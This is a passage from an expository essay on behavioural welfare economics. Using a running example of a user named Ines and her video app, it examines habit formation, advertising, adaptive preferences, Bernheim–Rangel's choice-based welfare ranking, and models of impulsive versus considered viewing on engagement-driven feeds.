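Without the January habit, Ines would skip the fights in February, because skipping would give her 4 and watching only 3. With the habit, she watches them even though they now give her only 1, because stopping would give her −2. The table is a single set of preferences, although an observer would say that her tastes had changed. Watching in both months is her best plan, with a total of 6, while abstaining in both would give her 1. If a well-meaning friend had deleted the app on New Year's Day, she would have lost 5.

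Suppose instead that January was also an ordinary month, when doing something else would have scored 4. Abstaining in both months would then total 8 and watching in both would still total 6, so a foresighted Ines would abstain. If she overlooked the effect on February, she would watch in January, since 5 is more than 4, and keep watching because stopping would hurt by then. Her viewing record would be the same as that of the lonely, foresighted Ines, but her total would be 2 lower than if she had abstained.

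The theory therefore defends her choices only if she foresees the habit. Becker and Murphy's model does have a testable implication about foresight: an addict who learns that the price will rise next year should cut back now. But someone could look ahead to next year's price and still underestimate how much the habit will change her, so passing that test would not show that her foresight was good enough. (Economists have since measured addiction to social media with models that also allow for failures of self-control.)

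### Advertising as part of what people buy

Stigler and Becker apply the same method to advertising, which Galbraith thought created desires. They suppose that a household gets from a product an amount of some deeper good, such as prestige:

Z = g(A) · x

where x is the quantity of the product, A is the advertising for it, and g rises with A. If the product costs p, a unit of prestige costs p/g(A). When advertising doubles g, a watch that costs the same as before supplies twice the prestige, so prestige becomes cheaper and people buy more watches. Their wish for prestige hasn't changed.

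They add that the household may believe "correctly or incorrectly" that it gets more from the product. This possibility of error makes the argument a much weaker defence of the resulting choice. If advertising wrongly persuades Ines that a vitamin drink prevents colds, she believes the price of preventing a cold has fallen when it hasn't. Her wish to avoid colds is sound, but her purchase is the same kind of mistake as Norma's choice of the wrong box.

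In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), Becker and Murphy explained advertising in a way that doesn't depend on beliefs. They treated an advertisement as a good in its own right that complements the product, as butter complements bread. More butter makes people want more bread without changing their tastes, and a film of a great boxer's career might make people want to watch his next fight in the same way. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman had earlier judged advertising first by people's tastes before it and then by their tastes after it. Becker and Murphy needed only one set of tastes, covering every combination of product and advertisement.

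Suppose a boxing broadcast costs 4 euros. It is worth 3 euros to Ines on its own and 6 after she has seen a trailer, and she would pay 1 euro to avoid watching the trailer. She would not buy the broadcast without the trailer, but after seeing it she buys and comes out ahead by 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 euro. The trailer has made her want the broadcast and left her better off by her own preferences, which have not changed.

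If the trailer is so unpleasant that she would pay 3 euros to avoid it, she ends up 1 euro worse off. She still buys the broadcast, because she has already sat through the trailer when she decides, and the purchase gains her 2 euros. Her purchase therefore shows that the broadcast was worth its price to someone who had seen the trailer, but it can't show that seeing the trailer made her better off. An economist would need to know whether she would have chosen to watch the trailer, but companies usually attach their advertisements to something else that people want to see. The same is true of a feed that plays the trailer automatically.

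### Choice with no further standard

All these arguments defend choice as evidence of something else, such as lifetime utility. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer deny that economists need choice to be evidence of anything else. They argue that economic theories are about choices, so evidence about brain activity or feelings can neither confirm nor refute them. When standard economists call a policy better for someone, they mean that the person would choose it. They use this idea to study, for example, whether an institution could last or whether everyone affected would agree to replace it. Gul and Pesendorfer see improving people's goals as work for therapists rather than economists.

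This position avoids most objections to inferring welfare from choice, because it no longer makes that inference. It doesn't need Bernheim's premise that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, nor does it depend on where a taste came from. If Ines would vote in June to keep the app, a government considering a ban should expect her to oppose it, whether she learned to like the app from her sister or from the app's recommendations.

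But Ines may want to know whether the app has been good for her. On this view, she is asking either what she would choose or a question that economists do not answer. Asking what she would choose doesn't settle the matter, because in January she would have refused the viewing habits she has in June, and in June she would refuse to go back. Both are facts about choice, and Gul and Pesendorfer offer no further standard for deciding between them.

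### Tastes that favour the status quo

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change but tries to save welfare economics. He compares a welfare economist to someone measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod could still be useful if its length changed in a known way.

In his simplest model, a person's tastes this week depend only on what she consumed last week. Let θ(x) stand for the tastes she has after consuming the bundle x. Her tastes favour the status quo if, for any two bundles x and y:

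If θ(x) ranks y above x, then θ(y) ranks y above x.

The same must hold with "at least as high as" in place of "above". Von Weizsäcker's illustration is a man who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris. Once he has moved to Paris, he must still prefer it. Fixed tastes meet the condition automatically. (Von Weizsäcker calls tastes that meet it "adaptive preferences", a phrase philosophers use for preferences that people have lowered to fit poor options.)

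The condition does not settle every comparison, since a woman choosing between Berlin and Paris may prefer whichever city she lives in. Von Weizsäcker therefore considers what he calls improvement sequences, in which a person prefers each new bundle to the previous one, judging by the tastes the previous one gave her. A sequence is circular if it returns to its starting point. He assumes that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are if they expect it not to be circular, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. He considers this assumption weak, and it is the only part of his model of the individual that compares one set of tastes with another.

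His first theorem connects the condition to these sequences:

If tastes favour the status quo, and are continuous, non-satiated and regular, then no improvement sequence is circular.

Continuity means that small changes in bundles or tastes don't reverse a strict preference. Non-satiation means that more of everything is better. With two goods, regularity means that indifference curves through the same bundle from two different sets of tastes either coincide or meet only there. With more goods, he adds a condition that allows replacing any intermediate step with a mixture of the bundles before and after it.

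The extra assumptions matter, as he shows with an example of three bundles. Call them cooking, history and fights:

| Tastes after a week of | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | History | Cooking | Fights |
| History | Fights | History | Cooking |
| Fights | Cooking | Fights | History |

Ines prefers history to cooking after a week of either. In the same way, she prefers fights to history and cooking to fights, so her tastes favour the status quo. She nevertheless goes from cooking to history to fights and back to cooking, and approves of every step.

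The second theorem goes in the opposite direction. It assumes that improvement sequences never circle, that tastes are continuous and non-satiated, and that what a person ends up buying at constant prices does not depend on her initial tastes. Under these assumptions, her tastes favour the status quo, and there is a fixed function V such that V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. V looks like the utility function of someone whose tastes never change, and economists can recover it from the person's long-run purchases.

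### A case that moves forward and a case that circles

A numerical example, which is not von Weizsäcker's, shows the theorems at work. Suppose that after a week of a lessons and b clips, Ines judges any other week by a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of √a/(√a + √b) on lessons and the rest on clips. The more lessons she has watched relative to clips, the more she cares about lessons. Her scores for three possible weeks are then:

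| Tastes after a week of | 16 lessons, 4 clips | 9 lessons, 16 clips | 4 lessons, 36 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 lessons, 4 clips | 10.1 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| 9 lessons, 16 clips | 7.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| 4 lessons, 36 clips | 5.7 | 13.9 | 20.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. Starting from the first week, Ines would reject the third week, since 8.3 is less than 10.1. But she would accept the second, and with the tastes she has after it, she would accept the third. She would still approve of each step afterwards, and no series of steps she approves of could take her back to the first week.

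In this example, V is √a + √b, which equals 6, 7 and 8 for the three weeks. V rises with every step she approves of. The ratio of the new V to the old is an average of √(new lessons/old lessons) and √(new clips/old clips), weighted by her current tastes. This average is never below the product of the same two terms raised to their weights, and that product is above 1 whenever she prefers the new week.

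Novelty-seeking tastes can violate the condition even when there are only two options. Suppose that after a week with a cooking channel Ines will pay 1 euro to switch to a boxing channel, and after a week of boxing she will pay 1 euro to switch back. After 52 weeks she has the channel she started with and 52 euros less. Von Weizsäcker's own example is a man who sells his piano for 500 euros, misses it, and buys a similar one for 700. If someone then gives him 200 euros, he is back where he began, even though he approved of every step. Von Weizsäcker argues that other people would exploit such tastes, and that learning and evolution would tend to eliminate them.

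He doesn't regard an ordinary liking for variety as a counterexample. People who eat meat one day and want fish the next have a stable taste for alternating, which shows up if we look at their choices by the week instead of by the day. The same reasoning would apply to Ines. If the unit is a fortnight, she is paying 2 euros for a fortnight with both channels, and nobody is exploiting her. Whether her tastes cycle therefore depends on how long a period the economist chooses, much as the consistency of the dinner guest's choices depended on how the apples were described. To tell whether she is being exploited, the economist would have to know whether she enjoys the alternation or feels cheated each time, and her payments are the same in both cases.

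### From the person to the policy

Von Weizsäcker concludes from this that applied welfare economics remains valid in a free society whose citizens have tastes of this kind. His simplest example is a new bridge. Suppose it costs 5 million euros and is worth 6 million to the town, given people's tastes before it is built. Once people use it, they grow attached to it, and its value to them rises to 8 million. The decision to build looks right both before and after. If the novelty wore off instead and the value dropped to 4 million, the town would regret building it.

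The guarantee does not hold in reverse. If a bridge is worth 4 million to a town before it is built and 8 million afterwards, an economist who uses present tastes will reject it at any cost between the two, although the town would have been glad of it. Von Weizsäcker accepts this conservative bias and thinks it far better than the opposite one, because people have to decide before they act.

His third theorem extends the result to a whole society, where a project changes tastes, the new tastes change behaviour, and the new behaviour changes tastes again. He has to assume that social preferences favour the status quo in a similar way. He also assumes that if society prefers a project to doing nothing, it prefers whatever citizens then freely make of it, even if it would have rejected that outcome had it been proposed directly. This second assumption would mean counting Ines's week of 36 clips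 as an improvement on her first week because she reached it by free steps. He acknowledges that this is no longer purely consequentialist. Someone who thinks the outcome matters too will think he has assumed much of what the theorem was supposed to establish.

The evidence that tastes favour the status quo is uneven. Von Weizsäcker cites studies of habit in consumer demand and experiments in which people value a coffee mug more once they own it. Both are good evidence of attachment to particular things. He also offers the success of Western societies as a kind of "proof", but that success has many other possible explanations.

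### What attachment can and cannot establish

Suppose a feed could make Ines fond of whatever it supplied. After a month of fights she would prefer fights, and after a month of cooking she would prefer cooking. Her tastes would satisfy the non-reversal condition, which requires only that she still prefer an option after adopting it if she preferred it before. With this feed, she would prefer any option after adopting it.

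A defender of von Weizsäcker can reply that this justifies nothing. If Ines preferred cooking in January and autoplay gave her a month of fights, the change was never an improvement by her January tastes, so it belongs to no improvement sequence. The reply is correct, but it means that only her approval beforehand can support the change, not her contentment in February. Von Weizsäcker does not always apply this standard. He praises entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have rejected but later endorse. The same reasoning would justify praising a feed that can attach her to anything, whatever it showed her. He also treats people's tendency to stay with a default as a sign that their tastes favour the status quo, without asking who set the default.

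Requiring approval beforehand would exclude the autoplay case, but not a feed that proceeds by small steps. Ines began with 16 lessons and 4 clips a week, and she approved two steps that brought her to 4 lessons and 36 clips. The feed could instead have offered her 36 lessons and 4 clips, which she would have accepted at once. V equals 8 for both final weeks, so they are equally good by von Weizsäcker's measure. By her original tastes, the week with 36 lessons scores 17.3 and the week with 36 clips scores 8.3. Once she had settled into either, she would strongly prefer it to the other. The feed's designers can pick whichever week earns them more, and neither the approval condition nor V counts against their choice.

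The condition does give two useful guarantees. A person whose tastes meet it will not want to undo a change she preferred in advance. If the other assumptions of the first theorem also hold, nobody can take her money through a series of apparent improvements that returns her to where she started. Neither guarantee concerns the quality of her tastes. A smoker who wanted his first cigarette and still wants to smoke twenty years later meets the condition, just as the man who was happy to move to Paris does. Approval also counts under the condition even if it was based on a misleading thumbnail.

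Von Weizsäcker's model lets tastes depend only on the person's own past consumption and leaves the influence of other people for later work, so no outside party chooses the steps. This omission matters little if Ines picks her own way among many competing suppliers, as Hayek assumed. But if a single company decides which improvement to offer her next, and can predict how attached to it she will become, that company comes close to the kind of producer about which Hayek conceded Galbraith would have a point.

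## The case for trusting some choices and setting others aside

An economist who distrusts choices prompted by a misleading thumbnail could still judge welfare by people's choices and drop only those that rest on such errors. Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel first worked out what to conclude from choices that contradict each other, and Bernheim later added a rule for deciding which choices to drop.

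### Choices that depend on the frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a pair (M, d). M is the menu, and d is the frame, such as the default, the order of a list or the moment of choosing. C(M, d) contains whatever the person would choose in that situation. They then define the unambiguous choice relation, P*:

x P* y if, in every situation (M, d) where x and y are both available, y is not in C(M, d).

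Under P*, x ranks above y if a person never chooses y when she could have x. If her choices are consistent and do not depend on the frame, P* is the ordinary revealed preference ranking. If the frame sometimes reverses her choice between two options, P* leaves them unranked.

Bernheim gives the example of a person who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. He concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, without looking for a true price within that range. A policy that gives her the object at a cost of $2 therefore makes her better off, and one that costs her $6 makes her worse off. If it costs $4, her choices don't settle whether she is better or worse off.

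The analyst has to decide which features of a choice belong to the frame and which to the option. Bernheim and Rangel ask what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person chooses is part of her act of choosing, so they assign it to the frame. They treat hunger as a circumstance that affects what food does for her, and describe an option by what she would eat in each state of hunger.

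This approach assumes that people care about the frame only because it affects what they end up with. Bernheim (2008, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*) shows why observing choices alone cannot remove the need for that assumption. Someone who splits a prize equally to avoid guilt might be happier if another person imposed an unequal split in his favour. His choices could never reveal this, because he would feel guilty if he chose the unequal split himself.

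### Why the ranking has no cycles

P* has no cycles if every finite set of options appears as a menu in at least one of the situations that count, and the person chooses something in every situation.

Suppose cooking ranks above history and history above fights. Now offer Ines all three. She won't choose history, because cooking is available, or fights, because history is available. She must therefore choose cooking while fights are available, so fights cannot rank above cooking. The same argument works for a chain of any length. (It doesn't show that cooking ranks above fights, since she might still choose fights when history is missing from the menu.)

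Bernheim and Rangel give an example of what happens when a menu is missing from the data. Suppose an economist sees Ines choose only from menus of two, and she chooses cooking over history, history over fights, and fights over cooking. P* is then cyclic. If the economist learns that she would choose cooking from all three, P* no longer ranks fights above cooking, and the cycle disappears.

They also prove that P* is the most discriminating criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules choice if it ranks some available option above the one she would choose. A criterion that ranked nothing would never do this, but it would be useless. Suppose a rival criterion ranks x above y where P* does not. Then in some situation she chooses y although x is available, so the rival overrules her choice. Any criterion that never overrules choice can therefore rank only pairs that P* also ranks.

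### Which choices to discard

Respecting every choice would include respecting those based on false beliefs. In his 2016 revision, Bernheim therefore divides the work into two steps. The economist first discards choices that do not merit deference, and then applies P* to the rest. Bernheim classes a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. The person misunderstood her options or what they would lead to, given the information she had.
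2. She would choose a different available option in a setting where she understood them.

Norma took the yellow box because she misremembered what was in it. Her choice meets both conditions if she would take the red box after looking inside. If she had liked pears better than apples, the same memory lapse would have led her to the right box, and her choice would not have been a mistake. The first step corrects her indirect judgment about which box to take but relies on her direct judgment about which fruit she likes. The economist can therefore identify the mistake without first knowing her "true" preferences, and without supposing that an inner rational agent holds them.

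Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the box and wishes she had taken the apples, she may just have changed her mind. But if she says she forgot that the box held pears, she has attributed her choice to a false belief.

A change of choice between frames is not enough to justify setting a choice aside either. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax, and treated purchases under the ordinary labels as mistaken, although their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim replies that the new labels may have led shoppers to weigh the cost differently. He is more confident about a man who values $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days differently from a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth the same, apart from rounding. If the man also fails a test on compound interest, an economist has grounds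 to discard his choices about the growing $10 and keep those about the promised $24.

### An evening with and without autoplay

Suppose Ines's app offers her a video clip, an article and an advert. With autoplay on, she ranks them clip, article, advert. With it off, she ranks them article, clip, advert. She would then make these choices:

| Menu | With autoplay | Without autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Clip, article, advert | Clip | Article |
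| Clip, article | Clip | Article |
| Clip, advert | Clip | Clip |
| Article, advert | Article | Article |

She never chooses the advert when either of the others is available, so both rank above it. She sometimes chooses the clip over the article and sometimes the reverse, so P* leaves those two unranked. Replacing the advert with either would make her better off, but an economist could not say whether replacing the clip with the article would.

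If the economist discards the autoplay choices, the remaining column gives a complete ranking: article, clip, advert. If the economist discards the other column instead, the clip ranks above the article and the advert stays last. The result depends on which column, if either, contains mistakes.

Suppose Ines expects the clip to last a minute, but autoplay keeps her watching for forty. When someone tells her this in advance, she picks the article. Her original choice then meets both of Bernheim's conditions, so the economist can discard it. But suppose she knows about the forty minutes and taps the clip anyway, because it appeals to her more at midnight. She hasn't misunderstood anything, so the economist keeps the autoplay column, and the ambiguity remains.

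Many people would call that midnight choice a failure of self-control. Bernheim resists that judgment as a general rule, because people may also plan too much and enjoy the moment too little. He makes an exception for addictive substances, citing evidence that they make the brain exaggerate the link between a cue and the reward that follows. To extend this exception to feeds, an economist would need comparable evidence about them.

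Bernheim would not treat the question as settled if Ines switched autoplay off in her settings. He regards that as another choice among the same options in a third frame, and gives it no special authority. If it agreed with her choice in one of the other two frames, that would not discredit her choice in the remaining one.

### When the system never shows the other frame

Now suppose the company never turns autoplay off. The record then contains only the first column of the table, and P* ranks the clip above the article and the article above the advert, with no apparent ambiguity. An economist who examined both frames and found good reason to discard the second would get the same ranking, but here nobody has examined the second frame.

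P* ranks x above y only if Ines never chooses y when x is available, so removing a situation from the record can add rankings but cannot remove any. An adaptive system that keeps offering the frames and menus it has found to work leaves other situations out of the record, which will make her ranking look more certain than it is.

If the feed never offers the clip and the article together, the definition, read literally, leads to the absurd result that each ranks above the other, because Ines has never chosen either one when the other was available. Requiring that every set of options appear on some menu rules this out, but the records of a feed that shows only a small part of its catalogue won't meet that requirement.

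Bernheim and Rangel intend P* to cover what a person would choose in every relevant situation, including unobserved ones. Economists therefore have to fill the gaps, for example by running an experiment that turns autoplay off for randomly selected users. Bernheim also lets them predict missing choices from other evidence, such as how satisfied people say they are. Either method is better than assuming that the missing choices would agree with the observed ones.

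Missing frames are a problem even if Ines's tastes never change. If they do change, so that she prefers cooking lessons in January and fights in June, the framework allows two treatments. The economist can count the date as part of the frame, but then can't rank lessons against fights, and loses more comparisons as the feed reverses more of her choices. Alternatively, the economist can treat her tastes as a circumstance, like hunger. Lessons are then better for her given her January tastes, and fights are better given her June tastes. Under neither treatment can the economist tell whether the change itself was good for her.

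### A changed taste that involves no mistake

Suppose that in June Ines knows exactly what the fight clips are like. She also knows that the feed gave her the taste for them, and she still prefers them. Bernheim's framework offers no ground for calling this preference a mistake. He argues that an analyst who disagrees with an informed direct judgment merely has a different opinion about what makes a good life. (He and other colleagues later developed a theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.)

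Under the framework, an economist can still object to how she acquired the taste. Suppose that in January she began watching every night without realising that this would change what she liked, and would have refused had she known. Her decision to begin was a mistake, and the economist should not cite it as evidence that the habit made her better off. The economist can also discard later choices that depend on false beliefs, for example if the clips have persuaded her that her street is dangerous when it isn't. But if her June taste depends on no such belief, her June choices still count as evidence of what makes her better off.

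This standard is hard to apply when experience changes tastes. In January, Ines had seen little boxing, so she may have refused to watch it because of a poor guess about what it was like. Finding out what she would have chosen with full understanding would require showing her a lot of boxing, which might change her tastes. An economist who then discarded the January refusal as uninformed would be judging the case by the taste that the feed produced.

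In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) doubts that many real choices express direct judgments. Norma presumably wants an apple for its taste or for her health, and she could be wrong about either. Sunstein writes, "Friendship might be an intrinsic good; not so much apples." Whether a choice expresses a direct judgment also depends on how broadly one describes the person's aim. If Ines just wants to see a fight, her choice of a fight clip is a direct judgment, and Bernheim would defer to it. If she wants a pleasant evening or a good life, the clip is only a means, and she may have misjudged it.

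Bernheim anticipates part of this objection. He says that someone familiar enough with apples and pears understands what eating each will do for her, so her choice between them reflects her direct judgment. This is convincing for fruit, whose effects are quick and familiar, but less convincing for a feed, whose effects may build up over months and differ from one user to the next.

Sunstein also thinks direct judgments can be wrong. People may die early for something that is not worth it on any plausible account of welfare. He would therefore presume that informed and unbiased people know what is good for them, but let evidence about their welfare rebut the presumption. Someone could then object to Ines's June taste even if she fully understood it. But the objection would need an account of what makes her life go well, which her choices alone do not supply.

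### People who overlook what their choices do to them

The economists Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, study people who ignore how their actions affect their own psychological state. Let a be an action, p the person's psychological state, and u(a, p) her welfare. Her action determines her state, so p = π(a). A rational person takes this into account:

She chooses the action a that makes u(a, π(a)) as large as possible.

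The person who overlooks the effect treats her present state as fixed. She settles on an action a if, in the state that a produces, no other available action looks better:

u(a, π(a)) ≥ u(b, π(a)) for every available action b.

Their first example is a man deciding whether to drink. Alcohol adds 1 to his welfare and being drunk subtracts 2:

| | Drunk | Sober |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | −1 | 1 |
| Abstains | −2 | 0 |

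In either state, drinking looks better by 1, so he drinks. He expects to stay as he is, but he ends up drunk with a welfare of −1. Abstaining would have given him 0. Because he consistently chooses to drink, P* ranks drinking above abstaining, even though drinking is worse for him. Ines made the same kind of mistake in the case where she began watching in an ordinary January without thinking about February.

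A person like this can also get stuck. In another of Dalton and Ghosal's examples, a customer could switch to a better energy supplier, but she dislikes losses and judges the switch from her present position. With a standard measure of loss aversion set at 3, staying scores 1 and switching appears to score only 0.5. If she switched and got used to the new supplier, she would score 1.5 and would not want to return. Both habits are stable, but switching is better. The stability of Ines's viewing in June is therefore weak evidence that it suits her.

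Sometimes such mistakes do leave traces in choices. The following scores come from one of their numerical examples, with the options relabelled as videos. Cooking leaves Ines calm, history leaves her curious, and fights leave her restless:

| | Calm | Curious | Restless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| History | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fights | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the app offers only cooking and history, she could settle into either. Cooking leaves her calm, and she prefers it when she is calm. History leaves her curious, and she prefers it to cooking when she is curious. If the app adds fights, she can no longer settle on history, because she prefers fights when she is curious. She can't settle on fights either, because they leave her restless, and then she prefers cooking. Adding fights therefore leaves cooking as the only option she can settle on.

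Dalton and Ghosal (2018), in *Self-fulfilling Mistakes*, show that a pattern of choices fits people who overlook such effects exactly when it satisfies two of Sen's axioms, α and γ. Under α, an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Under γ, an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when they are combined. Rational choices satisfy α and a stronger axiom, β. Under β, if a person would be willing to choose either of two options from a small menu, then she would be willing to choose either or neither of them when more options are added. Ines's choices among the three videos break β, because adding fights eliminates history but not cooking. The drinker's choices satisfy all three axioms, so satisfying them doesn't rule out the mistake.

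In the 2011 paper, Dalton and Ghosal propose another test, which compares a choice between menus with a choice from a menu. Suppose a diner prefers a restaurant where nobody may smoke to one where everyone must, but smokes in a restaurant that allows both. In their model, one of the two choices must be bad for her, although the choices alone do not show which. Ines would fail this test if she preferred an app with only lessons to an app with only fights, but watched fights on an app that offered both. Bernheim could reply that the two situations are different frames, and that Ines may weigh her options differently in each without misunderstanding either.

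Bernheim's first step can handle the drinker if he wrongly expects to stay sober, because he then misunderstands the outcome of his choice. But Bernheim also needs a setting in which the drinker understands what drinking does and abstains. Without one, Bernheim would suspect the economist of inventing the preference for sobriety. Dalton and Ghosal don't need such a setting, because they assume that the drinker can compare his satisfaction when drunk and when sober on a single scale. This is reasonable for someone who knows both states well. It is a much stronger assumption if the state includes Ines's tastes, because she may rank the states differently with her January tastes than with her June tastes.

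## The case for looking behind choices to an underlying preference

After Bernheim discards Ines's mistaken choices, he may have few left from which to judge her welfare. Many behavioural economists go further by treating a choice as the result of both an underlying preference and errors, such as inattention or a false belief, that keep the choice from expressing that preference. If they understood the errors well enough, they could correct for them and work out what Ines prefers, even if she has never chosen it.

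In a well-known 1977 account, the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Philosophers call these informed preferences. If Ines takes a herbal pill to help her sleep, but the pill keeps her awake, her informed preference is not to take it. Economists can't observe such preferences directly, because nobody meets Harsanyi's conditions.

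### Correcting a mistaken belief

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to correct for mistaken beliefs. An economist uses a person's bets to infer what she believes, then compares her beliefs with the facts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) summarises this method before criticising the wider approach.

Suppose the feed has shown Ines many clips of bicycle thefts, and she pays 250 euros a year for insurance that would pay 1,000 euros if someone stole her bicycle. An economist offers her a choice between two bets. One pays 100 euros if thieves take a particular neighbour's bicycle this year, and the other pays 100 euros if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She takes the bicycle bet when the urn holds fewer than 30 red balls and the urn bet when it holds more, so she acts as if the risk of theft were 30%. If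 police records put it at 5%, Kőszegi and Rabin would call the gap a "revealed mistake in beliefs". The insurance would pay out an average of 300 euros a year if the risk were 30%, but it pays out only 50 at the true risk of 5%. Unless Ines is extremely averse to risk, she would not buy it if she knew the true figure.

The method assumes that Ines prefers more money to less and a better chance of a prize to a worse one, which few people would dispute. It also depends on the theft records. Choices alone cannot separate preference from error, so the economist needs some outside standard. No similar record shows whether a fight clip is better than a cooking lesson.

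### Signs that a choice misstates a preference

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, define normative preferences as those that represent a person's actual interests. They identify five circumstances in which choices are more likely to depart from these preferences, and take most of their evidence from saving and investment.

Some of the most striking evidence comes from passive choice, in which people accept a default. At four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans, 25% to 43% of employees had joined six months after being hired when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Complexity also matters. Each additional ten funds on a plan's menu was associated with participation 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. At two other firms, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points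 when employees could accept a single ready-made plan, although every other option remained open.

Another warning sign is limited personal experience. People learn to return rented videos on time by paying late fees, but a worker doesn't find out whether she is saving enough until it is too late. Marketing can also mislead people. Fees for funds that track the same 500 American shares differ by a factor of about ten, and Beshears and colleagues attribute investors' willingness to pay the high fees partly to branding.

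The remaining circumstance is a choice between the present and the future. Suppose that going to bed at eleven costs Ines 4 in missed videos tonight and gains her 6 in rest tomorrow, and that she gives anything later than today half its weight. On Monday, when she makes plans for Friday, both count half:

½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1

She therefore plans to go to bed at eleven. On Friday night the videos count in full:

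½ × 6 − 4 = −1

She stays up, so her choices reveal one preference on Monday and the opposite one on Friday. An economist with enough data could estimate the factor of one half, but would need a further assumption to call it an error, for example that delay alone does not make a benefit less valuable. Beshears and colleagues make this explicit in their version of the method, which combines a model of behaviour that economists estimate from data with normative axioms that they have to defend on other grounds.

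Ines's feed shows most of these signs. It plays videos by default, draws on a vast catalogue, advertises each video with a thumbnail and offers pleasure now that leaves her tired tomorrow. These signs make an error more likely but don't prove one. The enrolment figures show that many employees went along with whatever their company had chosen, but not how many of them were better off in the plan.

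### Impulse and considered value on a feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the errors of someone watching a feed. They assume that the company wants to benefit its users but observes only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a video appeals to Ines's impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to stay. Her considered side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for the time she will lose to impulse. Four quantities describe an evening:

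- v̄ is the average value of a video to her considered side while she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time that one video takes.
- q is the probability, after each video, that her considered side still wants another.
- p is the probability that a video appeals to her impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, as with potato chips.

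While her considered side is interested, Ines watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once that interest ends, she gets nothing more from the videos, but she keeps watching for as long as each one appeals to her impulsive side. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. Together, the two phases give

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to her = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

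If the value would be negative, she does not open the app, and both are zero. A higher q raises both quantities, provided that v̄ is greater than W. A higher p raises the number of videos and lowers the value. With v̄ = 3 and W = 1, four versions of the feed would work out like this:

| | Videos she wants | Videos added by impulse | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 4/5, p = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
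| q = 8/9, p = 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| q = 4/5, p = 4/5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| q = 4/5, p = 10/11 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

If Ines goes from five videos to nine, the company can't tell from her viewing whether the value of her evening has risen from 10 to 18 or fallen to 6. If the company keeps raising p because viewing keeps going up, she will eventually watch 15 videos and get nothing out of the evening. Any further increase makes her stop opening the app, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when p is the only thing the company can vary, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with a value of zero.

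People can also watch more and benefit less without acting on impulse. Suppose p = 0 and the company replaces short repair lessons with a drawn-out series, so that v̄ falls from 3 to 1.5 and q rises from 4/5 to 9/10. Ines now watches ten videos instead of five, but the value of her evening falls from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content people watch most differs from the content that benefits them most, the most-watched content must have either a higher p, or a higher q and a lower v̄, than the most beneficial content.

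The company also should not aim for the lowest p, because gripping videos are often better too. If v̄ = 3 + 0.8p and q is still 4/5, the evening is worth 10 at p = 0, 11 at p = 1/2 and 9.2 at p = 4/5.

The number of thumbnails involves a similar trade-off. If each thumbnail has one chance in five of catching Ines's impulsive side, a menu of three will catch it about half the time, and a menu of ten about nine times in ten. A longer menu gives her considered side better options but makes it less likely that this side will make the choice.

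### What the company would need to know

To tell the two evenings of nine videos apart, the company needs evidence about p, q and v̄ other than session length. It could ask Ines how many videos she had wanted to watch, and she would answer nine in one case and five in the other. It could also ask many users how satisfied they were after long and short sessions. If p is greater than q, so that impulse tends to last longer than interest, then in the model satisfaction falls as sessions lengthen beyond a certain point.

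Some evidence comes from behaviour that companies often leave out of their measures of engagement. If sessions grow longer but fewer people open the app, those with better things to do may be staying away. A company could also insert a break into the feed. People who are still interested will carry on afterwards, while those who were scrolling only on impulse will leave, so many departures suggest a high p. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably has the higher p.

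These tests rest on assumptions about the user, for example that a break interrupts her impulse and doesn't just annoy her. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions cannot come from data alone. They also stipulate, rather than show, that the considered side holds a person's actual preferences.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) argues that a recommender should make no suggestion, or a more cautious one, when a net benefit to the user is uncertain. This is sensible advice, but a company following it must still estimate what the user gains, and so must decide which of her preferences count.

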